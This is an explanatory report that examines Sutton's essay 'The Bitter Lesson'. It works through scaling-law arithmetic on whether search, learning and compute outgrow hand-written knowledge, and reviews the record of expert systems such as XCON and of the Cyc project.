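# The Bitter Lesson and Compounding Returns: Do Search and Learning Scale Differently from Hand-Written Knowledge?

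## What the bitter lesson claims

The bitter lesson is a thesis about the history of artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that, in the long run, general methods that can use more and more computation outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, coined the name in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay he posted on his website on 13 March 2019. Other researchers have since cited the essay hundreds of times, and many of them accept its thesis.

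Sutton's field is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour using a reward, a number that goes up when it does well. He and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for laying the foundations of the field. They began working together in 1978, and Sutton was working at the AI company DeepMind when he wrote the essay, according to the biography ACM (2025) published when it announced the award. He was therefore a party to the dispute, since he had already worked for four decades on learning, one of the two methods he favours in the essay.

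### One game, three kinds of program

The essay contrasts writing knowledge into a program by hand with letting the program find what it needs by search or learning. Tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) is small enough to illustrate all three approaches.

Hand-written knowledge means facts, rules, features or strategies that people enter into a program directly. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, used a hand-written list of rules for tic-tac-toe. The program follows the first rule that applies: complete a row of three; block the opponent's row; make a fork, which is a move that threatens two rows at once; stop the opponent's fork; take the centre; take the corner opposite the opponent's; take any corner; take any side. With these eight rules it never loses and needs almost no calculation. It would play the same moves on a computer a million times faster.

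Search means finding a good answer by generating and testing many candidates. A search program for tic-tac-toe contains the rules of the game and no strategy. For each legal move it works through every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on until the game ends. It scores each final board (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and carries the scores back up the tree, taking the highest at its own turns and assuming the lowest at the opponent's. Then it plays the move with the best guaranteed result. The program has no notion of a fork, yet it plays forks, because the lines in which it makes one end in wins. There are 26,830 possible games if one ignores rotations and reflections of the board, so a modern computer can try them all almost at once. In chess no computer can reach the end of every line. The program has to stop at some depth and estimate who is ahead, and a faster machine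 gets further before it stops. (The estimate is also a place where hand-written knowledge can come back in.)

Learning means setting a system's internal numbers automatically, from data or experience. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) described a learning player he had built out of matchboxes. It had one box for each of the 287 positions that the opening player can face, and each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. To make a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and read off the colour of the bead that rolled to the front. After a loss, the operator removed the bead played from each box used in that game. After a draw, each of those boxes gained one bead of the colour played, and after a win it gained three, so moves that had led to good results became more likely. Michie also simulated a version of the scheme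 on a computer at about a game a second; a faster computer would give such a learner more practice in the same time. When both sides learned, both played at a near-expert level after a few hundred games. The learner did less well against an opponent that moved at random. Neither of two runs reached faultless play, and Michie thought the rewards and punishments were so strong that the machine had adjusted its play too much on too little evidence.

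Michie did put some of his own knowledge into the machine. He treated a position and its rotations and mirror images as the same position, which in his example reduced seven apparent moves to four. This is a general assumption designed into a learning system, rather than advice on how to play. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias, and this report calls it built-in structure. One of the harder questions in interpreting Sutton is how far his warning against human knowledge extends to built-in structure.

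Matchboxes are impractical for large games such as backgammon, which has about 10^20 positions and would need a box for each. A neural network replaces the boxes with one long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights. For tic-tac-toe, its input could be nine numbers, one for each square: 1 for the program's own mark, −1 for the opponent's, and 0 for an empty square. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. The last layer gives a score for every possible move. During training, the program repeatedly measures how far the output is from what it should be, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because all positions share the same weights, practice on one position changes the network's play in similar ones, including some that were not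 in its training. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

Compute is the amount of calculation a program performs. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For game programs, they may instead count the positions examined.

Playing strength also needs a scale, usually the Elo rating, on which a given difference in points always means the same expected score. If one player is rated d points above another, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, 200 points 76 percent and 400 points 91 percent. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains a steady 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, so people looking at the same record can disagree about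 whether its growth is linear or exponential.

### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from a generalization of Moore's law, that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Moore's law itself is an observed trend in the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

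That has held up reasonably well since he wrote. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. An older Epoch AI analysis of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI now runs on, put the doubling time at 2.46 years. Such figures leave out part of the cost of computing. The series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, covers the purchase price of the chips but not electricity, cooling or buildings.

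Sutton argues that most researchers have worked as if the computation available to their programs were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available. With a doubling time of 2.46 years, the computation that a dollar buys grows a little more than twofold over a three-year project. A clever set of rules might well improve performance more than that growth does. Over twenty years, that computation grows about 280-fold.

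But cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in compute. The compute used to train the leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and a price improvement of 49 percent a year accounts for only a factor of 1.5. Most of the rest must come from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Sutton calls the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for his lesson, which is too simple an explanation for the last few years. His conclusion still holds, because it requires only that compute keeps growing, whatever the cause. But budgets can't keep growing this fast for as long as prices can keep falling, so the gains the lesson predicts may come more slowly in the long run than they have recently.

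Sutton concedes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but he gives three reasons why they do in practice. Time that a researcher spends on one is not spent on the other. People become psychologically committed to the approach in which they have invested. Methods full of human knowledge also tend to become complicated in ways that make it harder for them to use more computation. An experimenter can test the third reason, which concerns a technical property of programs, by removing the knowledge and seeing what happens. The first two concern the behaviour of a research community, so only historical evidence bears on them.

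He then makes four historical observations, which are the core of the essay. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. Doing so always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter for the researchers who built in knowledge, because an approach they found shallow beat the one they cared about. Researchers used to call general techniques such as search and learning "weak methods" and techniques that drew on specific knowledge "strong methods", which hints at how the field once ranked the two.

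Sutton supports the observations with four cases: computer chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He introduces them as some of the most prominent among many, but gives no rule for choosing them and does not look for counterexamples. All four are also tasks with a clear score, such as winning a game or identifying the right word or object. Four prominent successes make a pattern plausible, but they cannot show how often it fails. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a dissenting reply, *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), within a week.

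The essay ends by advising researchers to stop looking for simple ways to build in the contents of minds, which Sutton calls endlessly complex. His examples of what to leave out are simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He says researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" with which a program can discover such things for itself. Yet his own account of vision praises modern networks for using only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter at every place in the image, so the network need not learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. That is an assumption about space, and a symmetry, and people built it in. Read strictly, the two passages contradict each other, though they can also be read together as advice to build in as little as possible.

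There is a similar gap over human data, meaning the text, labels, game records and measurements that people make and a system learns from. In the speech case, Sutton credits "learning on huge training sets", so he counts such data as part of learning, even though it is full of human knowledge. He is now much more critical of that kind of learning. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient".

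### What Sutton did not write

The words "compounding" and "linear" do not appear in "The Bitter Lesson", though many people who cite the essay remember it as claiming that search, learning and compute bring compounding returns while the return from hand-written knowledge grows linearly.

Sutton uses the word "exponentially" about the cost of computation. This leaves open how much a program gains from each extra unit of compute, and that gain could keep shrinking. He writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", meaning that they keep benefiting from more computation however much there is. That description fits a method that needs ten times the compute for each equal step of improvement, as well as one whose improvements accelerate.

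Sutton makes a stronger claim about hand-written knowledge than the popular version, in which its benefits grow linearly. He says they plateau. If another thousand rules always brought the same improvement as the last thousand, his third observation would be false.

The linear version does appear in later literature. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), which sides with Sutton's history, discusses projects such as FrameNet and PropBank, in which people marked up the meaning of sentences by hand. It concludes that the formal approach to language "scaled linearly with human effort". The annotators were slow, expensive, inconsistent and limited in number. The linear relationship here is between labour and annotations. Doubling the annotations might make a program perform twice as well or barely better.

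Other readers have interpreted the essay differently. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, the essay gave rise to the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need", even though Sutton acknowledges the benefits of human knowledge. *SimpleEvol* (2026), which concerns the automatic design of algorithms by language models, paraphrases the essay more mildly, saying that human knowledge "sometimes" brings short-term gains, where Sutton writes "always", and "often" fails to bring breakthroughs later. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds a useful distinction between knowing about a domain and specializing in it. The bitter lesson is not an argument against specialized systems. As compute grows, people may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system may still do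 better if it works only on proteins.

The popular reading can be separated into six claims. The first four are Sutton's, and the last two are later additions. Some could be true even if others are false. For example, scaled search and learning could account for every breakthrough on record and still bring diminishing returns.

1. Hand-written knowledge helps early. With Sutton's "always", one well-run project that gained nothing from it would be a counterexample; as a tendency the claim is much safer.
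2. Hand-written knowledge plateaus. The evidence for this would be performance that levels off while people are still adding knowledge.
3. Hand-written knowledge later gets in the way. Either the knowledge makes a program worse at using additional compute, or it keeps researchers busy while a better method waits.
4. Breakthroughs come from scaled search and learning. Here it matters how much of a winning system's advantage came from compute, and how much from new ideas that people had about the method or the domain.
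5. Returns from search, learning and compute compound. "Compound" can mean that the inputs grow, that each unit of input brings more than the last, or that improvements speed up further improvement, and the evidence differs for each.
6. Hand-written knowledge accumulates linearly. This could be true of the number of rules in a system and false of what the system can do with them.

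## What compounding and linear growth would look like

In a savings account, compounding means that interest earns further interest. In AI, it can mean that an input such as compute grows exponentially. It can also mean that returns rise, so that the second billion operations improve a program more than the first billion did. Or it can mean feedback, where earlier gains speed up later ones, as when a better AI system helps researchers build the next one.

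Growth resembles compound interest only when there is feedback, with earlier gains helping to produce later ones. A saver who pays in twice as much every year has an exponentially growing balance even if the account pays no interest, and nobody could work out the interest rate from the deposits alone. The falling cost of computation, from which Sutton starts, corresponds to the growing deposits, so it can't by itself show whether there is feedback.

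### Exponential compute, linear progress

Suppose a program's performance P rises with the logarithm of its compute C:

P = a + b·log₂(C)

Here b is the number of points the program gains each time compute doubles. If compute starts at C₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years C = C₀·2^(t/T), and substituting gives

P = a + b·log₂(C₀) + (b/T)·t

The first two terms do not change with time, so performance rises linearly at b/T points a year even though compute grows exponentially. Each doubling of compute adds b points and requires adding as much compute as the previous total.

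Some records show this pattern. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points to OpenAI's charts for o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem at length before answering. In these charts, o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rises roughly in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. While training compute has grown fivefold a year, the best score on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models like o1 appeared, or about 6 points per doubling of training compute. Models without such reasoning gained only 6 points a year, so b can change when people find a better way to train or use a model.

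Researchers more often measure error, and fit it with a power law:

L = A·C^(−γ)

This kind of fitted curve is called a scaling law. A is the error at one reference unit of compute, and γ, the scaling exponent, sets how fast error falls as compute grows. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line and γ is its steepness. With γ = 0.1, each doubling of compute cuts the error by 7 percent, and halving the error takes ten doublings. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law for language models had an exponent of only 0.05, as Forethought points out, so halving the error took twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute.

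If compute doubles every year, a power law with γ = 0.1 takes 7 percent off the error L every year. The yearly drop in error gets smaller, but in the same data 1/L, a measure of accuracy, grows exponentially at 7 percent a year. Doubling that accuracy takes 1,024 times the compute. Returns per unit of compute would rise on this measure only if γ were greater than 1.

Real scaling laws usually include a floor, an amount of error that no compute can remove. In language, for example, the next word is partly unpredictable. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) uses such a law to calculate how error falls over time, assuming a constant yearly budget of physical resources and an exponent of 0.063. If computing efficiency doubles every two years, Lu's equation predicts that the error above the floor falls by 25 percent after ten years. If efficiency never improves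 and compute only accumulates linearly, that error falls by 14 percent. Exponential growth in compute therefore helps offset diminishing returns but does not eliminate them.

The value of a system may still grow faster than its accuracy, as Forethought notes. If a task has 100 steps and fails when any step fails, a system with an error rate of 4 percent per step completes it 2 percent of the time. Halving the error rate three times raises that to 13, then 37, then 61 percent. A buyer would see a useless product become useful, even though each halving is an equal step along an ordinary scaling law. Evidence of rising returns therefore has to specify whether the returns are measured in accuracy or in value.

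### A head start or a crossing

We can now compare two methods on the same task. One has human knowledge built in, and the other is general and makes twice as many errors at the reference compute. The numbers here are illustrative.

If both exponents are 0.10, the method with knowledge has error A·C^(−0.1) and the general method has error 2A·C^(−0.1). The general method then needs 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10 = 1,024 times the compute to reach the same error. That multiple is the same at every scale, so the curves never cross. Knowledge gives a constant-factor gain in compute but doesn't change the exponent.

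If compute doubles every year, the head start lasts ten years. If compute grows fivefold a year, as training compute recently has, it would last a little over four. For someone with a fixed budget, who gains only from better chips, it would last about 17 years, or 14 to 23 given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. A researcher with both knowledge and compute would stay ahead for good, although a rival with no knowledge and 2,000 times the compute would still win.

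If the general method has the larger exponent, the curves cross. If its exponent stays at 0.10 and the other method's is lowered to 0.05, the errors are equal when 2·C^(−0.10) = C^(−0.05). This gives C = 2^20, about a million times the reference compute, which would take twenty years if compute doubled every year. In general, a method that starts with h times the other method's error catches up at C = h^(1/d), where d is how much larger its exponent is.

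The table gives the error of each method, with the knowledge-based method's starting error set to 1.

| Method | Start | After 10 doublings | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, exponent 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Knowledge, unable to use more compute | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knowledge, exponent 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knowledge, exponent 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
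| Knowledge, exponent 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Sutton's word "plateaus" describes the row that stays at 1.00, where the general method catches up after ten doublings. In the bottom row, knowledge has raised the exponent, and the lead of the method that uses it grows from twofold to nearly sixfold.

The crossing point is very sensitive to d, the difference between the exponents. If d is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the crossing moves from 2^20 to 2^100 times the reference compute, which no computer will reach. A critic could therefore accept that general methods win "in the long run" and still argue that they will never overtake hand-written knowledge in practice.

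False knowledge can also cause a crossing by raising the floor. A spelling program with the fixed rule "i before e except after c" will get "weird" wrong however much compute it has. A general method without the rule will eventually overtake it, even if the two exponents are equal.

### Which assumptions change the exponent

For some kinds of built-in structure, mathematicians can calculate whether the gain is a constant factor. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) studied kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from the similarity between examples. In their setting, error falls with the number of examples n as n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where s measures the target's smoothness and d is the dimension of the input space. They proved that no method can beat this rate in the worst case.

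Building a finite number of symmetries into a learner multiplies the effective number of examples by that number. A tic-tac-toe board has eight rotations and reflections, so by this logic Michie's assumption about his matchboxes was worth at most eight times the data, at any scale. A continuous symmetry, such as rotation by any angle, can lower d and so raise the exponent. With s = 3, reducing d from four to two raises the exponent from 0.60 to 0.75. These exponents concern data, but the same distinction between a constant multiple and a higher exponent applies to compute.

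Convolution, which Sutton allows, builds in two assumptions: locality, because each filter covers only a small patch of the image, and weight sharing, because the same filter is applied to every patch. In *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) found that locality is key to the exponent of the learning curve and weight sharing is not. Their derivation used heuristic methods from physics.

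Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, exactly solved a related model in which networks learned from examples labelled by a convolutional network. When the P positions in the input were independent, a network with shared filters learned exactly P times faster than one with a separate filter at each position, a constant-factor gain. The gain from locality grew slowly with D, the number of features at each position. A filter of the right width needed a number of examples proportional to D, while a wider one needed a number proportional to D·log D.

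In the next experiment, the positions were correlated, as neighbouring patches of a photograph are. With the learning rate tuned to the length of training, the network without weight sharing did better early and the one with it did better late. This is the reverse of Sutton's history, in which built-in assumptions help early but not in the long run. But a convolutional network generated the labels, so the assumption behind weight sharing was guaranteed to be true. It may not hold in real problems.

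Researchers disagree about whether the exponents for large language models can change much. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of today's models fix the exponents, and that details of architecture and data alter only the multipliers. They estimate the exponent for compute at 1/6, for error above the floor. A method with twice as much of this error as another would then need 2^6 = 64 times the compute to match it, and the two methods' curves would not cross. Their evidence is that curves with these exponents fit several families of models well. But the exponents are hard to estimate precisely. For the effect of data in the Chinchilla family of models, the original analysis gave 0.28 and a replication gave 0.37. That gap is wider than the 0.05 that separates "never" from "twenty years" in the illustration above.

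Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, raised the exponent in a simplified model from 0.12 to 0.31 by changing only the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. They leave open whether this holds for large models. An optimizer contains no knowledge of the domain, so a human idea can improve the exponent without being the kind Sutton warns against. Others report changed exponents in practice. For example, *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a change from symmetry in networks that predict forces between atoms, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports one from the choice between two types of language network.

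### A growing stock of rules

Hand-written knowledge needs a separate model because its main input is people's time. If a team has 10,000 working hours a year, each rule takes ten hours to write, and existing rules need no upkeep, the team adds 1,000 rules every year indefinitely. This is the linear growth of the popular reading.

But rules interact. Someone who adds an exception for penguins has to find every earlier rule that relies on birds being able to fly. R rules form R(R − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that one pair in 5,000 interacts and that each such pair needs an hour of upkeep a year. At 5,000 rules, upkeep takes a quarter of the team's time and growth falls to 750 rules a year. At 10,000 rules, upkeep takes all of the team's time and growth stops. A team twice the size would stop growing at about 14,000 rules. If the designers can keep each rule from interacting with more than a few others,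 upkeep grows in proportion to the number of rules, and a team twice the size can maintain twice as many.

An experiment in Ngai and Yarowsky's *Rule Writing or Annotation* supports part of this model. It compared two ways of using people's time to build a program that finds simple noun phrases. Seventeen students wrote rules, and seven others labelled sentences from which a program learned. Labelling had a higher average score at every amount of labour, even though the comparison used only the six best rule writers. Ngai and Yarowsky argue that rule writers must keep earlier rules in mind, which eventually limits growth, whereas anyone can combine two sets of labelled sentences. The students worked for only hours, so the experiment did not reach such a limit. Labelling had a limit too, since each trained program scored close to the accuracy of the person who had labelled its data.

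Ordinary software provides longer records, with mixed results. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, state as a law that the complexity of a program in real-world use rises unless people work to reduce it. Yet the financial system they studied grew from 977 modules to 1,902 over ten releases, and then to 2,699 over the next ten. Its growth slowed only mildly, so the increasing work of upkeep does not always stop a program from growing. Some researchers model such growth by assuming that each release adds an amount inversely proportional to the square of the program's size. *A comparison of black-box models for software evolution*, a thesis from Texas Tech University, reports that this model fits some systems but not others.

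The number of rules is also a poor measure of what a system can do. People tend to cover the common cases first, so performance flattens even when the number of rules grows linearly. Suppose a task has a million kinds of case, and the r-th most common kind turns up 1/r times as often as the most common. If each rule covers one kind, the first 1,000 rules cover 52 percent of the cases that come up. The next 1,000 add only 5 percentage points. Even 100,000 rules, a century's work for the team above, would cover only 84 percent.

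Reuse, by contrast, can speed up growth. A rule that every mammal has a heart applies to every mammal added later. If 100 general rules each apply to 1,000 facts, the program can draw 100,000 conclusions, and doubling both numbers quadruples the total. If existing rules also make new ones quicker to write, the number of rules can grow exponentially. The same pairs of rules that create upkeep may also yield new conclusions, so we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether a large rule base will stall or accelerate.

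Learning systems may face the same long tail of rare cases. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives scaling laws from such a tail, although Liu and Gore think power laws can arise without one. If the tail is the cause, hand-written rules and learning both have diminishing returns, and the popular contrast between them comes largely from how fast their inputs grow. Where performance rises with the logarithm of the input, a steadily growing stock of rules gives progress that keeps slowing, and exponentially growing compute gives linear progress. Calling the rules "linear" and the compute "compounding" would then overstate the progress from both.

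### No learner without assumptions

A researcher cannot avoid all this by building in nothing, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published the version for search in 1997.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simple counting argument about a learner that must assign a whole number from 0 to 18 to each input from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit those three observations, and exactly one in nineteen of them gives any particular answer for 0. A learner with no preference among the functions has therefore learned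 nothing about 0, and more compute will not help. Experience with earlier problems does not help either, because predicting the next problem from past ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies.

In search, the theorem covers programs that use only the scores of the candidates they have tried. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a program that looks for the lowest point by moving downhill does no better than one that moves uphill. The theorem does not apply to the tic-tac-toe program that examines every game, because no games are left unseen.

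None of this makes general-purpose learning impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he uses equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not claim that real problems follow it. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for simple explanations may be enough to learn them. Wolpert's answer to arguments of this kind is that such a preference is also an assumption. Both points can be true, which leaves a narrower dispute about which assumptions to build in, and how many.

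Sutton's advice to build in only "meta-methods" is one position in that dispute, and is in effect a bet that a few broad assumptions suffice. Ebtekar and colleagues give it some theoretical support by describing an ideal learner that favours short programs and has unlimited compute. A rival can beat this learner only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. Knowledge is then a head start of limited size, as in the case of equal exponents. But the limit can be large, and no real computer can run the ideal learner, so we can't tell from the theorem how long a head start lasts in practice.

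### Telling the cases apart

An experimenter can distinguish a head start from a crossing by running both methods at several scales and plotting the error above the floor against compute, with both axes logarithmic. Parallel lines mean a constant-factor gain. If the general method starts behind and the lines converge, they will cross at a larger scale; if they spread apart, knowledge has raised the exponent. A line that bends until it is flat indicates a plateau. The range of compute has to be wide. If the general method has an exponent of 0.10 and the knowledge-based method has one of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute might only reduce the general method's error from 2.00 to 1.78 times the other's, and noise could easily hide that change. A thousandfold increase would reduce it to 1.42 times.

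The useful evidence about a rule base's growth is a record of working hours and regular tests on new cases. If ability grew linearly, each new rule would take as long to write as the last and add as much to the score. If upkeep caused a plateau, maintenance would take up a growing share of the hours. If rare cases caused it, people would keep adding rules at the old pace but the score would barely move. If new rules could reuse earlier ones, later rules would be quicker to write or would each add more to the score.

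The three senses of compounding also make different predictions. If progress depends on an exponentially growing input, it should slow soon after growth in compute slows. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. If returns are rising, each added unit of compute would bring more progress than the one before. A rising gain per doubling would not be enough to show this. If there is feedback, progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and their compute stayed constant. Leading companies are unlikely to hold both constant for long, so researchers have to estimate the feedback from periods when everything was growing.

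## Expert systems and Cyc: what happened as hand-written rules accumulated

Arithmetic alone does not show whether a large rule base stalls, grows steadily or accelerates. The best evidence comes from the projects with the most rules, many of which were expert systems, the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. An expert system does a specialist's job using rules that specialists helped write. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) contrasted this approach with reasoning from first principles, which they considered too slow for large practical problems.

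### From rules to conclusions

Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive but forgets the controller that the drive needs, and the cabinet is already full. An expert system might have these three rules:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller.
2. If a component has no free slot, add an expansion cabinet.
3. If a cabinet has no power supply, add a power supply.

At first only rule 1 applies. The new controller has no slot, so rule 2 applies next. The new cabinet has no power supply, so rule 3 applies. Then no rule applies, and the program stops. It has added three parts, and the list of rules it used shows why. This process is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the program starts from a possible conclusion, finds the rules that would establish it, and checks their conditions. Mycin, a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised on antibiotics, used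 backward chaining.

The same code can apply rules about computers or rules about infections, so all the expertise is in the rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this the central principle of the field, under the old slogan "knowledge is power". His main evidence was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) lists how many structures remained possible for the formula C20H43N as Dendral used more of the chemists' knowledge.

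| Knowledge added, in order | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

The steps removed very different shares of the candidates. First principles removed about a sixth of those remaining, and the NMR rules removed all but one of a million. But the NMR rules also added a new kind of measurement, so some of that reduction came from the new data.

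Lenat and Feigenbaum, two leading advocates of hand-written knowledge, expected the returns from added knowledge to rise and then fall. For many practical tasks, they thought a program would need 50 to 1,000 rules to become competent, and each rule up to that point would help more than the last. About as many again would take it much of the way to expert level. After that, new rules would cover only rare cases and help less and less. They therefore predicted that performance on any single task would level off, although at the level of a human expert.

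They also answered the argument from faster computers, 32 years before Sutton's essay. Search time often grows exponentially with problem size. Faster hardware divides that time by a constant, they argued, while knowledge may reduce the exponent. They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating all humans at chess or understanding spoken words in real time, where a large enough speed-up could be enough. Sutton later used chess and speech as two of his four cases for the bitter lesson, so part of the disagreement is about how typical those tasks are.

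Feigenbaum called the main obstacle the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck." Experts can do their job but can't list the rules they follow, so the builders had to run an incomplete program, show the expert its mistakes, and turn each correction into a rule.

### XCON and its upkeep

The best-known commercial expert system, R1 (later called XCON), did the job in the example above. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in a huge number of combinations, and someone had to check that each order would work. DEC first tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built R1 to correct orders and draw diagrams of how the components of a system, typically about 90, fitted together. McDermott reported in *The Formative Years* (1981)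 that DEC had used R1 regularly since January 1980. R1 needed little search because its rules were usually enough to determine the next step.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and Middlesex University puts the saving at $25 million a year. This strongly supports the claim that hand-written knowledge helps early.

XCON started with several hundred rules and had about 6,200 after seven years, a net gain of roughly 800 a year. But most of the work went into revising existing rules. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the program's product knowledge changed every year. If that share applied to all 6,200 rules, people had to revise 2,500 to 3,100 of them a year, three or four times the net growth.

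Much of this upkeep was needed because DEC kept changing its products. Such upkeep can stop a rule base from growing even if no two rules interact. If half of all rules go out of date each year, a team can never maintain more rules than it could write in two years. XCON's performance remained satisfactory, but the program became harder and harder to change, so it is evidence of rising upkeep rather than of a plateau in performance. DEC responded by organising the hand-written knowledge better. It designed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier and began to rewrite XCON in it.

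Medicine changes more slowly than a product catalogue. INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine from the University of Pittsburgh, covered about 500 diseases by 1982, after some 15 person-years of work, or about a week and a half per disease. On 19 published hospital cases, it did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the specialists who had discussed the cases in print. Its builders judged it too unreliable for clinical use. This kind of work can add diseases at a steady rate, but adding a disease evidently did not ensure that the program could diagnose it reliably.

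XCON was unusually large. Few expert systems had thousands of rules, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. The number of systems in use is uncertain. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote of over a thousand profitable ones, but the same year Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described theirs as one of very few rule-based systems ever to have entered operation. The surviving systems show that a company could maintain thousands of rules at considerable expense. We can't infer from them how many other projects stalled, or whether those projects stalled because they had no more useful rules to add or because they ran out of money.

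### Four decades of Cyc

Expert systems often failed absurdly outside their specialty. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases concluding that an old car with reddish spots had measles. Lenat thought such programs lacked common sense, and that people would have to write it down. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He later continued it at his own company, Cycorp, and led it until his death in 2023.

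Lenat's team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, recording what the writer assumed readers already knew. For example, a writer who describes smelting ore with coke assumes readers know that the metal is worth more than either ingredient. The team generalised this into a rule that the products of commercial processes are more valuable than their inputs.

Cyc's team wrote its statements, called assertions, in a logical language named CycL, which handles exceptions in two ways. An assertion can be true by default, so Cyc concludes that a bird can fly until someone adds that the bird is a penguin. Assertions also belong to contexts called microtheories, so "Socrates is alive" can be true in a context for 420 BC and false in one for today. The general procedure for drawing conclusions was too slow with so many assertions, so the team wrote special procedures for particular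 kinds of question, eventually more than 1,100. This fits Sutton's remark that building human knowledge into methods tends to complicate them.

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million assertions. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), gives a final total of about 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending. The team produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards. The number of assertions thus grew a little faster than labour, which is close to the linear growth assumed in the popular reading of the Bitter Lesson. Some of the improvement may have come from easier material, such as business rules that customers had already written down.

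Cyc's uses were modest compared with its aim. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) described a system that let doctors use questions in ordinary English to find patients, such as those who had bacteria after a particular heart operation. Another system looked for insider trading. It flagged one potential case by inferring that two people knew each other, because an organizational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other. Liu concludes that Cyc failed at its goal of general intelligence. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it a "magnificent experiment", but added that he had never managed to use it.

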